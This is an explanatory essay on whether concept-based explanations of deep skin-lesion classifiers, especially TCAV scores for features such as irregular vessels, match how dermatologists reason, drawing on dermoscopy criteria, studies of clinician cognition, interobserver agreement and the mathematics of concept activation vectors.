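# Do concept-based explanations of deep networks match how clinical experts reason about diagnostic features?

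## Diagnostic features, deep classifiers and what a match would mean

A concept-based explanation describes a machine-learning model's output in terms of features that people already name, rather than pixels. Researchers call these features concepts, and in medicine they are the ones clinicians use in diagnosis. For example, a program that classifies images of skin lesions might give a higher melanoma score when a lesion contains irregular blood vessels. Dermatologists also look for irregular blood vessels, and some researchers have taken such results as evidence that the program reasons about skin the way a dermatologist does. That inference has several steps, and a single result usually supports only one or two.

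### Dermoscopy and the seven-point checklist

Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells. A nevus, or mole, is a benign growth of the same cells, and an early melanoma can look very similar. In dermoscopy (called epiluminescence microscopy in older papers), the clinician examines the skin through a handheld magnifier that cuts out surface glare and shows pigment patterns and small vessels that the naked eye misses. If the lesion looks suspicious, the clinician removes it, and a pathologist makes the final diagnosis under a microscope.

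Clinicians conventionally work by pattern analysis, recognising the visible attributes of a lesion and judging them together. *AI-Enhanced 7-Point Checklist for Melanoma Detection Using Clinical Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes scored algorithms such as the seven-point checklist as simplifying this process. Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published the checklist in 1998, using 342 lesions with a confirmed diagnosis, of which 117 were melanomas and 225 were atypical nevi. They used 57 of the melanomas and 139 of the other lesions to calculate an odds ratio for each criterion, which is how many times higher the odds of melanoma are when the criterion is present, and kept the remaining lesions as a test set. A criterion scores two points if its odds ratio is above 5 and one point if it is below 5, according to *Seven Point Checklist*, an encyclopedia entry by De Rosa, Russo and colleagues,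 including Argenziano.

| Criterion | Points | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | A grid of pigmented lines that vary in colour, thickness and spacing |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | A structureless blue patch under a whitish, ground-glass haze |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | Dotted or irregular linear vessels |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | Brown-black extensions scattered unevenly along the edge |
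| Irregular dots and globules | 1 | Small round pigmented structures of uneven size, shape or placement |
| Irregular pigmentation (blotches) | 1 | Dark areas of uneven shape or distribution |
| Regression structures | 1 | White scar-like areas or fine grey-blue dots |

A lesion is suspicious if it scores 3 or more, which takes either one two-point criterion and one one-point criterion or three one-point criteria. De Rosa and colleagues report that the rule flags 95% of melanomas (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 75% of benign lesions unflagged (its specificity), in a series made up of doubtful cases. They also describe a later, simplified version in which any one of the seven criteria is enough.

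The criteria are conventions, and their boundaries have changed. An earlier consensus listed pseudopods and radial streaming separately, but the 1998 list combined them under irregular streaks, as the tutorial page *7-Point Checklist* shows.

### Irregular vascular structures

The third row of the table lists the feature that recurs throughout the debate about melanoma classifiers, which datasets usually label "irregular vascular structures". In clinical terms, it covers mainly dotted vessels and linear irregular vessels. Braun's *Linear irregular vessels* defines linear irregular vessels as red vascular structures that vary in size, shape and distribution. To distinguish them from harmless linear vessels, clinicians can use the glossary in dermoscopedia's *Terminology for vessel morphology*, which classes linear vessels as irregular when their sizes, shapes and curves differ and their arrangement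 looks haphazard, and as regular when short, fine ones predominate.

Visible vessels do not by themselves indicate melanoma. Argenziano and colleagues (2004), in *Vascular structures in skin tumors*, examined 531 excised lesions, all with visible vessels. Branching ("arborizing") vessels appeared in 82.1% of basal cell carcinomas, a different skin cancer, and 94.1% of the lesions with such vessels were basal cell carcinomas. Comma-shaped vessels were associated with ordinary dermal nevi, and hairpin-shaped vessels with seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth. The most frequent types in melanoma were linear irregular, dotted and mixed vessels, but dotted vessels also appeared in 77.8% of Spitz nevi, which are benign. Braun cites a study in which a third of melanomas had linear irregular vessels and 67.6% of the lesions with such vessels were melanomas. Linear irregular vessels therefore give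 a dermatologist a reason for suspicion but not much more, and a program that responded to redness, or to vessels in general, would not be responding to this feature.

In one example from De Rosa and colleagues, a lesion has irregular vessels and a central area of regression. The vessels score two points and the regression one, for a total of three, which classifies the lesion as suspicious. The pathologist found a melanoma 0.3 mm thick.

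### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one number for each possible diagnosis. A deep classifier computes these numbers in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by stored weights, adds the results in different combinations and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. The final numbers are the logits, and the largest logit gives the diagnosis. A standard formula turns logits into probabilities. For example, if the only possible diagnoses are melanoma, with a logit of 2, and nevus, with a logit of 1, the probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

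During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over thousands of images with known diagnoses until the logits mostly agree with the labels. The labels usually contain only the diagnosis, so the network learned whatever it computes about vessels because that helped predict the label.

Most concept-based methods split the network in two at some layer. In slightly simplified notation from *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores* (Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues), the first part turns an image x into activations o(x), a list of e numbers that can be pictured as a point in e-dimensional space. The second part, h, turns this point into logits, so the whole classifier is h(o(x)). Researchers can then check whether images with a feature lie in a different region of the space from images without it, and whether the melanoma logit changes when the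 point moves towards that region.

Researchers usually summarise a classifier's performance by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For melanoma, this is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind, so 50% is equivalent to guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. The RECOD laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil reached 87.4% for melanoma in a 2017 competition whose test set held 117 melanomas and 483 other lesions. Two classifiers can reach the same AUC by relying on entirely different properties of the images, which is why people want explanations as well as scores.

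### From where to what

Saliency maps are among the oldest of these explanations and are still widely used. A typical method computes how strongly the output responds to each pixel or region and draws the result over the image as a heatmap. The map shows where the classifier responded, but not which feature it responded to. If the map highlights the centre of a lesion, and the centre contains irregular vessels, a bluish haze and uneven pigment on the same few square millimetres, the classifier could be relying on any of them. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, make this point about dermoscopy in particular, where the signs of disease overlap and spread over the whole image, whereas a photograph of a car has its headlights in one place and its tires in another. Each heatmap also explains only one image.

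The concept-based method that Lucieri and colleagues used starts from a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a layer's activation space that separates images with a concept from images without it. It then reports a TCAV score, the share of images in a class whose score for that class would rise if their activations moved slightly along that direction. Another concept-based approach, the concept bottleneck model, is a classifier that must first predict the concepts and then compute the diagnosis from those predictions.

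Either way, someone has to supply images already labelled with the concepts. In dermoscopy, most of these come from two public datasets. Kawahara, Daneshvar, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) released one, now known as Derm7pt, in *7-Point Checklist and Skin Lesion Classification using Multi-Task Multi-Modal Neural Nets*. They count 1,011 lesion cases in it. *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021) gives a figure of over 2,000 because it counts images, and the set includes both clinical photographs and dermoscopic images. Every case is labelled for all seven checklist criteria. The other dataset, PH2, has 200 dermoscopic images: 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas. Its labels cover several checklist criteria along with asymmetry and colour, but not vessels.

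That leaves Derm7pt as the main source for irregular vessels, but it has few examples. The label counts in *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) show vascular structures as absent in 823 cases, so only 188 have vessels of any shape, including regular ones. Of those, 46 are labelled "within regression", which carries no checklist points. If an annotator had given that label to the vessels of the 0.3 mm melanoma above, the lesion would have scored 1 instead of 3 and passed as benign. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* nevertheless lists twelve concepts drawn from Derm7pt, with regular and irregular vascular structures as separate entries.

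### The claim and three strengths of match

The claim at issue is that a melanoma classifier reasons like a dermatologist if its output is sensitive to irregular vessels. Lucieri and colleagues come close to making this claim in general form when they list among their contributions an analysis "revealing agreement between reasoning process of doctors and deep models". Schwinghammer and colleagues write more cautiously that concept-based explanations could, "if done correctly", put a program's decisions in the language of the experts it assists. Neither group tested vessels as a concept, so the claim about vessels extends their argument to a new feature.

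"Reasons like" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed differs a good deal between them.

A match in features means the classifier uses the same features as the expert. A match in weights means it also gives them the same direction and importance. Suppose a classifier detects all seven checklist criteria perfectly and adds up points, with the same threshold of 3. It gives irregular pigmentation 3 points where the checklist gives 1, gives irregular vessels half a point where the checklist gives 2, and agrees with the checklist on everything else. This classifier matches the checklist in features but not in weights. The difference doesn't change the result for some lesions. *DermoGPT* (2026), a paper on language models that describe skin images, includes a reference description with linear irregular vessels, diffuse irregular pigmentation and no other criterion. The checklist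 gives that lesion 3 points and the hypothetical classifier gives it 3.5, so both call it suspicious. The checklist also gives 3 points to the thin melanoma with vessels and regression, but the classifier gives it only 1.5 and doesn't call it suspicious.

A TCAV score could not show the difference. As Lucieri and colleagues point out, it depends on how many images' melanoma scores would rise, not on how much they would rise. With accurate vectors, the TCAV score would therefore be at its maximum for both vessels and pigmentation.

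Expert rules also differ in how they weight features. Under the original checklist, irregular vessels count twice as much as irregular streaks, while under the simplified version either one is sufficient. Anyone who claims a match in weights has to say which expert rule the classifier is supposed to match.

A match in process means that the classifier reaches the diagnosis by the same steps as the expert. This is much harder to achieve, because experts do more than add up points. De Rosa and colleagues advise a biopsy of any pink lesion with an atypical vascular pattern and no other melanoma criterion, although it scores only 2. They advise excision when regression covers more than half of the lesion, regardless of its other features. For flat, moderately atypical lesions in patients with many atypical nevi, they recommend a second examination after three to six months. A classifier that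 receives one image and returns one set of logits cannot carry out that second examination, however closely its weights match the checklist.

### The links in the inference

To get from "the melanoma score is sensitive to irregular vessels" to "the classifier reasons like a dermatologist", all of the following have to hold:

1. Experts use irregular vessels in diagnosis, and agree well enough about which lesions have them for the name to pick out one feature.
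2. The vector that researchers label "irregular vessels" represents irregular vessels, as opposed to something that tends to accompany them, such as redness or the absence of pigment.
3. The classifier's output depends on the vessels, so that a change in the vessels alone would change the melanoma score.
4. The classifier weighs the vessels, and combines them with the rest of the lesion, as experts do.

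These are separate empirical questions. Dermatologists can answer the first without a computer, but even a good answer is not evidence about the network. If the vector mostly tracks redness, a high TCAV score is a finding about redness, not vessels, however statistically significant it is. Without the fourth condition, one can claim at most that the features match.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

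An explanation can fail in two unrelated ways, by lacking faithfulness or by lacking plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it convinces a human expert. Studies that ask clinicians for their opinion tend to detect only failures of plausibility. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, make nearly the same distinction in different terms. Their "causal validity" is whether the prediction changes when someone alters the highlighted feature, which is one test of faithfulness. Their "causability" is whether the explanation helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding, which requires somewhat more than being convincing. They hold that a model can satisfy either without the other and that clinical trust needs both.

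An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. For example, a tissue classifier's heatmap might highlight the edge of the glass slide. No pathologist would accept the slide edge as a reason for a cancer grade, but if masking the edge changes the grade, the heatmap is correct and reveals a defect that the developers need to know about.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a melanoma classifier might come with the explanation "irregular vessels", and a dermatologist might find the vessels in the image and agree. But when someone edits the vessels out, the melanoma logit doesn't change, because the classifier was relying on the uneven pigment around them. The explanation described the lesion correctly but was wrong about what the classifier used, and the dermatologist couldn't have known this from the image.

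Concept-based explanations are especially prone to the second kind of failure. Their vocabulary consists of features that clinicians take seriously, so even a mistaken explanation will tend to sound medically plausible. The twelve Derm7pt concepts in *Concept-Attention Whitening* don't include ruler marks, hair or surgical ink. If a classifier relied on ink, an explanation restricted to those concepts could include only dermatological features, not the ink.

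## How clinicians recognise and weigh diagnostic features

The seven-point checklist is an incomplete standard for judging whether a classifier reasons like a dermatologist, because a clinician who knows the checklist may still reach most diagnoses some other way.

### Two routes to a diagnosis

Psychologists distinguish two ways of reaching a diagnosis. In analytic reasoning, the clinician explicitly identifies features and weighs them, for example by adding up points on a checklist. In non-analytic reasoning, the clinician recognises the case by its similarity to earlier ones. Dore, Brooks and colleagues, in *Influence of Familiar Features on Diagnosis*, call this "an unconscious holistic process of matching against prior exemplars". A dermatologist could recognise a melanoma this way without deciding whether its vessels were irregular.

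Some evidence for non-analytic reasoning comes from the speed of experts' judgments. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with about 70% accuracy in 200 milliseconds, too little time to go through a list of signs. Experiments on diagnosis itself provide stronger evidence, because detecting an abnormality is easier than naming the disease.

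### What dermatologists learn with experience

If expertise consists of knowing which features go with which disease and how much each one counts, learners should master typical cases first, because these show more of the expected features, and experts' remaining errors should fall mostly on atypical cases. *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) tested this prediction at McMaster University in Canada. Six first-year residents in family medicine, six general practitioners and six dermatologists viewed 100 colour slides of 20 common skin conditions. For each condition, an academic dermatologist had chosen two typical slides and three atypical ones.

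The residents misdiagnosed 44% of the slides, the general practitioners 33% and the dermatologists 14.5%. After adjustment for the larger number of atypical slides, typical slides accounted for 40% of the residents' errors, 42% of the general practitioners' and 40% of the dermatologists'. The dermatologists' error rate was therefore about a third of the residents' on both typical and atypical slides. These results relied on one dermatologist's opinion of what is typical, so the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from general practitioners. The share was again nearly constant, at about 34% in all three groups. The errors don't look like carelessness, since dermatologists took an average of 17.5 seconds over a wrong diagnosis and 7.7 seconds over a correct one.

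In *The Development of Expertise in Dermatology*, Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) used the same design and added two groups of medical students. Accuracy rose from 21% among the students to 87% among the dermatologists. The dermatologists still made a significant proportion of their errors on slides that residents found relatively easy. The researchers concluded that the results conflict with any account of expertise as mastering complex rules and fit one based on rapid pattern recognition.

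That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. The constant share of errors counts against the idea that experts mainly acquire better weights for the same features. But an expert who saw every feature more reliably might also improve on both kinds of slide while still using features. In the 1988 paper, Norman and colleagues allowed that people may learn the defining features of each disease early in training and improve afterwards for other reasons.

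### The effect of a similar earlier case

If clinicians diagnose by comparing patients with similar cases they have seen, seeing one case should help them diagnose the next one that resembles it. In a follow-up described in the 1988 paper, general practitioners diagnosed 32 slides, half of which they had seen at least four weeks earlier when rating how typical the slides were. They misdiagnosed 46% of the new typical slides and 31% of the typical slides they had seen before. For atypical slides, the error rates were 60% and 48%. One earlier viewing therefore reduced the error rate by 15 percentage points for typical slides and 12 for atypical ones, although remembering a particular photograph is not the same as recognising that a new patient resembles an old one.

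Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) separated the two in *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task*. Residents and general practitioners first saw a set of skin cases and then diagnosed new cases of the same diseases, only some of which looked like an earlier case. The earlier cases helped more with the look-alikes. If they had only brought the name of the disease to mind, they would have helped equally with both kinds, and the test was multiple choice, so the name was always available. The effect was still present after two weeks. A later paper by Norman and colleagues reports an effect of 10% to 15% in accuracy, while *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* attributes "about 30% of diagnosis" in dermatology to similarity with a specific earlier case.

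Even the higher figure leaves plenty of room for analysis of features, and the mix of the two kinds of reasoning seems to depend on who is diagnosing and how. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2001) tested 12 preclinical medical students on cases that were typical or atypical, and similar or dissimilar to cases from a training phase. Both kinds of reasoning contributed to the students' diagnoses. The students did better with a similarity-based strategy, particularly on atypical cases, whereas residents did better with an analytic one. This is the opposite of a simple progression from rules to intuition. Müller (2025), in *Cognitive Robustness in Dermatopathology*, describes similar flexibility among skin pathologists and argues that they should use both strategies, depending on the case.

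*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* points out that only a few studies with modest samples have tested non-analytic reasoning in medicine, and that much of the supporting laboratory work used abstract stimuli and briefly trained undergraduates. The McMaster experiments make it likely that dermatologists recognise some melanomas by their likeness to earlier cases, but they used ordinary photographs of common skin disorders, so they don't measure how often this happens in dermoscopy.

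### How a suggested diagnosis changes the features clinicians report

The checklist assumes that a clinician first identifies the features and then derives the diagnosis from them. *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) tested whether a tentative diagnosis also affects which features are identified. LeBlanc showed 20 second-year medical students eight head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, each chosen as a classic illustration of a disease. Each photograph came with a short case history and a tentative diagnosis, which together suggested either the correct disease or a plausible wrong one. The students then listed every clinically important feature they could see.

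Two general internists had agreed beforehand on 21 visible features of the correct diseases and 25 features of the wrong diseases that someone might mistakenly see in the photographs, for example by taking tanned skin for jaundice. LeBlanc repeated the experiment with 20 family medicine residents.

| Features reported | Correct diagnosis suggested | Wrong diagnosis suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Students: features of the correct disease | 49% | 35% |
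| Students: features of the wrong disease | 5.7% | 26.5% |
| Residents: features of the correct disease | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Residents: features of the wrong disease | 8.4% | 23.8% |

Attention could explain the first and third rows, since a clinician who is thinking of a disease knows where to look. Attention alone does not explain the other two rows, because the wrong suggestion led people to report features that were not there. Four real signs could be mistaken for signs of another disease. For example, the swollen glands of a boy with mumps can look like the round face of Cushing's disease (a hormonal disorder). With the correct diagnosis in mind, residents named these four signs correctly 85% of the time and mistook them for signs of the other disease 2.5% of the time. With the wrong diagnosis in mind, the figures were 50% and 45%.

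Some clinicians objected that the case histories had made the wrong diagnoses unusually convincing. LeBlanc therefore ran a version with 40 students in which half of the suggested diagnoses came with a history that supported the other disease. Students were much less likely to accept a suggestion when the history did not match it, but suggesting the wrong diagnosis still raised their reports of its features from 15.4% to 26.3%. The history had no significant effect on those reports. In a further experiment, students who later received a competing diagnosis did not reinterpret what they had seen.

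These participants were beginners or near-beginners, but LeBlanc also describes an experiment by Hatala, Norman and Brooks that included cardiologists. When a heart tracing came with a history suggesting the wrong diagnosis, cardiologists, residents and students all listed more features of that diagnosis. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) found that both experts and students gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when someone described the key features of a photograph to them, although those features were clearly visible. Hannah and Brooks (2006) reproduced the bias towards a suggested category in the laboratory even with unambiguous stimuli, explicit rules and no time pressure.

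### The same effect among expert radiologists

The most detailed evidence about experts comes from radiology. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, studied bronchiolitis, a viral inflammation of the small airways in young children. Radiologists recognise it on chest X-rays by five signs. Four leading paediatric radiologists read 50 films, 26 of them ambiguous. For each ambiguous film, two radiologists received a history of fever, cough and rapid breathing, and the other two read that the film was a routine check of a well child before surgery.

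On ambiguous films of healthy children, the radiologists reported an average of 1.36 signs with the first history and 0.67 with the second. On ambiguous films of children with bronchiolitis, the averages were 1.79 and 1.50. The overall effect was statistically significant, but it became marginal (p = 0.09) when the researchers counted only signs the radiologists called definitely present.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that no one has to supply the diagnosis. Three expert radiologists read the 50 films twice, a week apart, with no history, and marked only the five signs. In 16 of the 150 pairs of readings, a radiologist changed all five marks on a film. If the radiologists had judged each sign separately, all five changes would have gone in the same direction in about one of those 16 pairs, but they did so in 14 of them. The radiologists seem to have formed an overall impression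 of each film and resolved their doubts about the individual signs to fit it.

Norman and colleagues did not regard this as a fault. A heart can look enlarged on a film merely because the patient was turned slightly, so a competent radiologist has to interpret the shadow in context. Starting from a diagnosis can even help. LeBlanc cites an experiment in which undergraduates who had learned to read electrocardiograms listed features more accurately, and diagnosed better, when they thought of a diagnosis first.

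An expert's list of features may partly follow from the diagnosis, which matters when comparing a classifier with the expert. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion looks like melanoma, searches it for supporting features, and interprets a few ambiguous red dots as irregular vessels. She then lists the vessels as evidence for the diagnosis, even though her first impression influenced how she interpreted them. If many of the labels in a dataset arose this way, "irregular vessels" would partly mean "looked like melanoma to the annotator". A classifier that had learned to recognise melanoma by any means would then tend to separate images with that label from those without it, even if it computed nothing about vessels.

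### Whether experts' reasons describe their reasoning

Dermatologists may not be able to say accurately how they reached a diagnosis. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for reasons, they often give whatever cause seems plausible. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that this went too far. They argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a task, but that their reports are less trustworthy when they explain themselves afterwards.

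On Ericsson and Simon's view, a dermatologist who thinks aloud during an examination provides better evidence of their reasoning than one who writes a justification later. Some spoken reports mention a resemblance to an earlier case. In interviews for *The impact of patient skin colour on diagnostic ability and confidence*, a medical student explained a diagnosis of angioedema (a swelling under the skin) by saying "I saw a kid with this last week, that looked similar". But thinking aloud can't reveal a comparison that the clinician doesn't notice making. In their 1991 experiments, Brooks and colleagues varied the procedure from giving a quick first impression to arguing for alternative diagnoses before choosing one. Similar earlier cases helped to the same extent whichever procedure was used.

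An expert's stated reasons, like a classifier's explanation, can therefore be plausible without being faithful. They don't record the steps that led to the diagnosis, but they are still useful because a colleague can check whether the lesion has those vessels.

### Measuring agreement between clinicians

A colleague who checks may disagree. Researchers usually measure interobserver agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

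κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each reported the feature at their usual rate regardless of the image. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two dermatologists check 100 images for irregular vessels. Both report them in 15 images, neither does in 65, and each reports them alone in 10. They agree on 80 images, so pₒ is 0.80. Each reports vessels in 25 images, so by chance both would report them in 0.25 × 0.25 of the images and neither would in 0.75 × 0.75. Adding these gives a pₑ of 0.625. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47. Although the dermatologists agree on 80% of images, of the 25 in which one reports irregular vessels, the other reports them in only 15.

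Kappa can be low despite high agreement when a feature is present in nearly all images or nearly none. Suppose that, out of 100 images, both dermatologists report vessels in 81, neither does in 1, and each reports them alone in 9. They agree on 82% of images, but each reports vessels 90% of the time, so chance agreement is also 82% and kappa is 0. Gwet's agreement coefficient avoids this by estimating chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of images in which the raters report the feature. It gives 0.78 for this example and 0.68 for the previous one, where kappa was 0.47, so the two measures aren't interchangeable.

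### Agreement on dermoscopic criteria

In a consensus meeting held over the internet, 40 experienced dermoscopists evaluated 108 lesions (Argenziano, 2003, *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions*). Agreement between them was poor for most individual criteria but fair to good for the diagnostic methods as a whole, and the mean kappa for decisions about how to manage the lesion was 0.53. When the same person evaluated the same lesion again, agreement was good to excellent. This probably means that each expert applies a fairly stable standard but that standards differ between experts. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera Álvarez, 2016) also found poor agreement on most criteria, among participants with varied experience.

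In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022) report a kappa of 0.37 for irregular vessels. Five dermatologists, two of them with less than five years of dermoscopy experience, evaluated 200 images, about half of them melanomas. If two raters with a kappa of 0.37 each reported irregular vessels in 25 of 100 images, they would both report them in only about 13 of the same images. If researchers took their example images of irregular vessels from one of these raters, the other would reject about half of them.

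Some of this disagreement might come from borderline images. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, tried to avoid these by asking 25 experts to submit clear examples of 31 features. Twenty experts then annotated the 248 images, with five experts per image. The table compares their results with those of Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues for the checklist criteria. The two columns use different measures, and the second is based on only eight example images per feature.

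| Checklist criterion | Kappa, Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues | Gwet's coefficient, Liopyris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 0.37 (irregular vessels) | 0.77 (dotted), 0.46 (linear irregular) |
| Irregular streaks | 0.45 (streaks or pseudopods) | 0.68 (branched streaks), 0.22 (pseudopods) |
| Irregular dots and globules | 0.38 (globules) | 0.78 (globules), 0.28 (dots) |
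| Irregular pigmentation (blotches) | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Regression structures | 0.47 | 0.91 (grey-blue dots), 0.72 (scar-like areas) |

Agreement on vessels depends a good deal on their shape. On average, 4.5 of the 5 readers marked dotted vessels on the images submitted as showing them, compared with 3.9 for linear irregular vessels and 1.1 for corkscrew vessels. A high agreement coefficient doesn't always mean that readers saw the feature. The coefficient for branched streaks is 0.68 mainly because the readers agreed that they were absent. On average, fewer than one in five marked them on images that another expert had chosen as clear examples.

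Experts agreed even less about where a feature was. Liopyris and colleagues divided each image into about 1,000 small patches and asked the readers to mark those containing each feature. In the example images for linear irregular vessels, all five readers agreed on 3.7% of the marked patches, and at least three agreed on 25%. For dotted vessels, the figures were 8.2% and 54%. Readers also often gave different names to the same area, and linear irregular vessels overlapped heavily with "polymorphous" vessels, a label for mixtures of several shapes. This disagreement affects any test that edits the vessels in an image or checks whether a classifier responds to the right place, because both require someone to mark the vessels first.

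### The expert standard for each strength of match

Researchers can test whether a classifier recognises the same features as experts by having several dermatologists label the same images, then checking whether the classifier agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The standard is therefore a range of expert opinion, and it is firmest for broad categories. When Liopyris and colleagues combined all the vessel types, Gwet's coefficient, a measure of agreement, rose to 0.87. But the diagnostic value lies in the shapes of the vessels, on which experts agree less.

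Published rules assign weights to diagnostic features, but there is no established measurement of the weights that dermatologists actually use. The checklist's points describe how features relate to melanoma, which may differ from how clinicians use them. Other rules weight the features differently and do about as well. Carrera Álvarez found similar, modest accuracy for all six algorithms tested. One could estimate clinicians' weights by fitting a statistical model that predicts their diagnoses from the features they report. But if the diagnosis influences the reports, as it did for the radiologists, this method will overestimate how much the features influenced the diagnosis. A better experiment would change one feature in an image and record how the clinician's diagnosis changes.

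There is no comparable standard for judging whether a network's reasoning process matches that of clinicians, because clinicians combine recognition and analysis in proportions that vary with the person, the case and the instructions. The experiments do provide some behaviour to compare. For example, seeing a single similar case can improve a clinician's diagnosis two weeks later. A classifier whose weights are fixed after training can't show this effect, because its output for an image doesn't depend on which images it has processed since training. Its training images did shape those weights, and it may respond to similarity to those images in some looser sense, but a TCAV score for irregular vessels wouldn't be evidence of that.

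## How a concept sensitivity score is computed and what it has shown

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) and the TCAV score in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) requires access to the classifier's internal values but no retraining, so researchers can apply it to a network that someone else built and to concepts that its developers never considered.

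### From example images to a vector

To compute a TCAV score for irregular vessels, a researcher first chooses a layer of the network and a probe set of positive images, which show the concept, and negative images, which are usually a random sample. The method defines "irregular vessels" only through these images. If one dermatologist chose the positives, the concept vector reflects that dermatologist's standard, and the choice of negatives can also change what the vector represents. Kim and colleagues sometimes used as few as 30 positive images, collected with a search engine.

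The researcher then runs every probe image through the first part of the network and records the activations o(x). A layer of an image classifier usually holds a grid of positions with several values, called channels, at each one. The researcher puts these values in a single row, so a grid of 8 by 8 positions with 100 channels becomes a point with 6,400 coordinates.

Next, the researcher trains a linear classifier to tell the positive points from the negative ones. This is a separate program, far simpler than the skin classifier. It looks for a vector v and a number b such that

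v · o(x) + b > 0

for the positive images and not for the negative ones. The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The points where the left side equals 0 form a flat boundary through the activation space, and v is at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the positive images. Scaled to length 1, v is the CAV.

The linear classifier will find a boundary even for a meaningless concept. With 6,400 coordinates and only 200 images, it can almost always separate any group of images from the rest, even a group chosen by tossing a coin. The classifier should therefore be judged on images it was not trained on, and Kim and colleagues held some back for this purpose. Colours were easy to separate at every layer of the networks they studied, whereas objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. High accuracy on held-back images means that the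 layer contains information related to the concept, but the rest of the network may not use it for the diagnosis.

### From a vector to a score

The researcher now takes images of one class, for example melanomas, and calculates how the melanoma logit would change if each image's activations moved slightly along v. If hₖ is the logit for class k, the sensitivity of image x is the directional derivative

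S(x) = lim(ε→0) [hₖ(o(x) + εv) − hₖ(o(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(o(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ gives the rate at which the logit rises as each coordinate increases. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so the researcher only has to take a dot product. The calculation leaves the image unchanged. The sensitivity describes the effect of a hypothetical change inside the network, and there may be no real lesion that would produce that change.

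The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of images in class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in class k)

A score near 1 means the concept raises the logit for nearly all images in the class, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, the CAV for irregular vessels is (0.6, 0.8), and the class contains five melanomas.

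| Melanoma | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 | Yes |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.60 + 0.40 = −0.20 | No |
| D | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 | Yes |
| E | (−0.4, 0.6) | −0.24 + 0.48 = 0.24 | Yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8.

Because the TCAV score counts only signs, it can hide a large negative effect. If melanoma C's gradient were ten times as long, (−10, 5), its sensitivity would be −2 instead of −0.2. The average sensitivity of the five melanomas would fall from 0.244 to −0.116, so on average the concept would count against melanoma, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a measure could include magnitude, but they chose the sign because it gives an easily interpreted number for a whole class.

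The score also covers one logit at a time, while the diagnosis depends on which logit is largest. If a small movement along v raises the melanoma logit by 0.3 and the nevus logit by 0.9, the sensitivity for melanoma is positive, but the model's output shifts toward nevus. Computing a TCAV score for each class wouldn't show this shift, because both sensitivities are positive.

### Comparison with random vectors

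Even a vector computed from two random samples of photographs has a TCAV score. To guard against such meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random sample of negative images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold because they test more than one hypothesis. In one layer of GoogleNet, a widely used photograph classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

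Swapping the labels on two random groups of images of equal size reverses the vector, which changes the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2. Both labellings are equally likely, so the scores of random vectors would average 0.5 if no sensitivity were exactly zero. A sensitivity of zero counts as "not positive" under either labelling, which pulls the average down. Some researchers therefore train a set of random vectors and use their average score as the baseline instead of assuming 0.5.

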